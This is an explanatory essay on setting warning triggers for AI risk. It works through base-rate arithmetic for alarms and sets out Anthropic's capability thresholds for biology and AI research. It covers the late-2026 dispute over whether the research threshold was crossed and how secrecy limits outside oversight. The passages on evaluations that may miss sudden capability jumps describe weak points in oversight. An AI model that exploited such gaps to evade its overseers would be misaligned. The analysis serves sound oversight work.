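A *trigger* is a signpost that a team has linked in advance to an action or a formal review. Choosing one means balancing missed events against false alarms, and the rarity of the event affects that balance more than most people expect.

Suppose the event has a 2% chance of happening in any quarter. A warning sign appears in 80% of the quarters in which the event happens, and in 10% of those in which it doesn't. In 1,000 quarters, the event will happen in 20, and the sign will appear in 16 of those. It will also appear in 98 of the 980 quarters without the event. So when the sign appears, the event happens 16 times in 114, or about 14% of the time.

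The team could wait for two signs before raising an alarm. If the signs are independent, both will appear in 64% of the quarters with an event (0.8 × 0.8) and in 1% of the others (0.1 × 0.1). An alarm would then be right about 57% of the time, but more than a third of events would occur without one.

The better rule depends on the stakes. If acting costs $5 and prevents a $100 loss, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is above 5/100, or 5%.

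| Rule | Events caught, of 20 | False alarms in 1,000 quarters | Chance that an alarm is right | Average cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | | 2.00 |
| Act on one sign | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.97 |
| Act when two signs agree | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Always act | 20 | 980 | 2% | 5.00 |

A team that watches only one sign should act when it appears. The alarm will be wrong six times in seven, but the 14% chance that it is right is well above the 5% threshold for acting. A team that watches two signs and sees only one should wait, because the absence of the second lowers the probability to 3.5%.

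Signs are rarely independent in practice. The KGB's offices in Operation RYaN seemed to confirm one another because they were all working from the same list from Moscow. Suppose the second sign tends to give false alarms when the first does, so that both appear in 5% of quiet quarters and in 70% of quarters with an event. Then only 22% of the quarters in which both appear will have an event.

The least certain figure is the 2%. If it were 0.5%, a single alarm would raise the probability to just under 4%, and the team should ignore it. The size of the loss can matter even more. With the original 2% and a loss of 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, and the team should act every quarter, because even with no alarm from either sign the probability would be about 0.1%. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and that precautions are cheap can therefore reasonably disregard signposts.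 Sarma and colleagues warn that, by this argument, a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any spending. They add that the losses from precaution, such as research that nobody pursues, are harder to see than the harms it is meant to prevent.

### The dispute over triggers

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires, but they also tell decision-makers to set explicit, concrete and observable triggers for reassessment. As part of their case against trip wires, they argue that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

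The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads only to a review of the plan. But the historical argument is weaker than it seems, because hardly anyone had promised to do anything when a model passed the bar exam. The lack of a response shows that a milestone prompts little action on its own, not that a promise would have failed.

The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were also split on whether regulators should set red lines, though almost all of them favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

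A sensible approach is to make small steps, such as holding a meeting, automatic and leave drastic ones to people. A false alarm that takes up half a day for four people does little harm, and nobody has to win an argument to get the meeting held. An automatic halt to a product, or a new law, would need a much more reliable sign.

The trigger must also come early enough to leave time for the response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments tie support for workers to measured effects such as job losses, but note that retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to build. If the response takes three years to build and the sign appears one year before the damage, the team has to start work before the sign appears. For dangerous abilities, where waiting for visible harm would be too late, they recommend acting before a model is released, based on what it can do.

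### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Some AI companies publish thresholds at which they plan to strengthen safeguards, and these are the closest thing in AI to triggers tried in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the few hundred world-leading specialists whose scarcity now prevents others from developing new weapons of this kind.

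Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two tests, which are whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and whether AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. Under the policy's definition of doubling, if improvements in computing and algorithms normally multiply to a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. The highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework was much harder to reach, requiring a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

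Anthropic keeps a public changelog, with old versions and marked-up text, so outsiders can see how the wording has changed. A rewrite in February 2026 defined the research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

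In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the difference between doubled productivity and a doubled pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so if computing grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. A team that had tied an action to doubled productivity would therefore have had to act much sooner than one that had tied it to a doubled pace of progress.

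The February rewrite also changed what happens when a threshold is reached. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like. That doesn't make the company's reasons false, but a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own threshold when that threshold is getting close.

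In November 2026 a public dispute arose over whether Anthropic had met the research threshold. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the estimate that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

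People still can't agree on whether the threshold has been met, even though it includes a number. It doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that the doubling has occurred when the estimate ranges from well below a factor of two to well above it, and it leaves the decision to Anthropic. A rule to use the central estimate, with a named outside judge, would probably have settled the matter within days.

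The biology thresholds have no such number. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by having specialist teams use it on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations. Anthropic decided the model had not reached the higher threshold.

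Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what score would have led to a different one. Anthropic could answer this by registering such a score before the next test, say 6 out of 10 for feasibility. His other concern is harder to address. He expects a sudden jump in ability at some point, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Part of his worry is that somebody will find a way around the models' present weaknesses, which could happen months after a model has passed its tests. Repeating the tests on released models would help, but it would find the jump only after it had happened.

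### What outsiders can't see

These methods work only if signs of progress reach the people watching for them. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest known model at the time. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but could not publish them until 9 November, 47 days later (METR, 2026). Such delays may get longer. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep in-house any models that can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep them in-house was that a public model would also speed up competitors. Those who expected public release pointed to the need for revenue.

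AI's share of AI research is even harder to observe. In June, Fortune (2026) relayed figures from Anthropic that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company adopted, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures are self-reported, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Staff surveys are no better as evidence. METR (2026) found that one Anthropic survey offered little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed very low risk at the time, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

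METR's later assessment had far better access, but readers still can't check most of it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so an outsider can use the estimate of a doubling but has to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. Such assessments are getting harder even with good access, as Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update.

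Secrecy weakens the evidence from a quiet quarter more than the evidence from a warning sign. In the earlier example, a quarter without a warning sign lowers the probability of the event from 2% to about 0.5%. If half of the signs never leave the company, the detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, and a quiet quarter lowers the probability only to 1.3%. The team should use the 40% detection rate for anything that happens inside a laboratory.

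Sarma and colleagues want the laboratories to track AI's share of their research themselves, in a standard format that they could exchange if they ever needed to coordinate. They expect each laboratory to hesitate, since the first to publish such figures would give information to its rivals and possibly its regulators.
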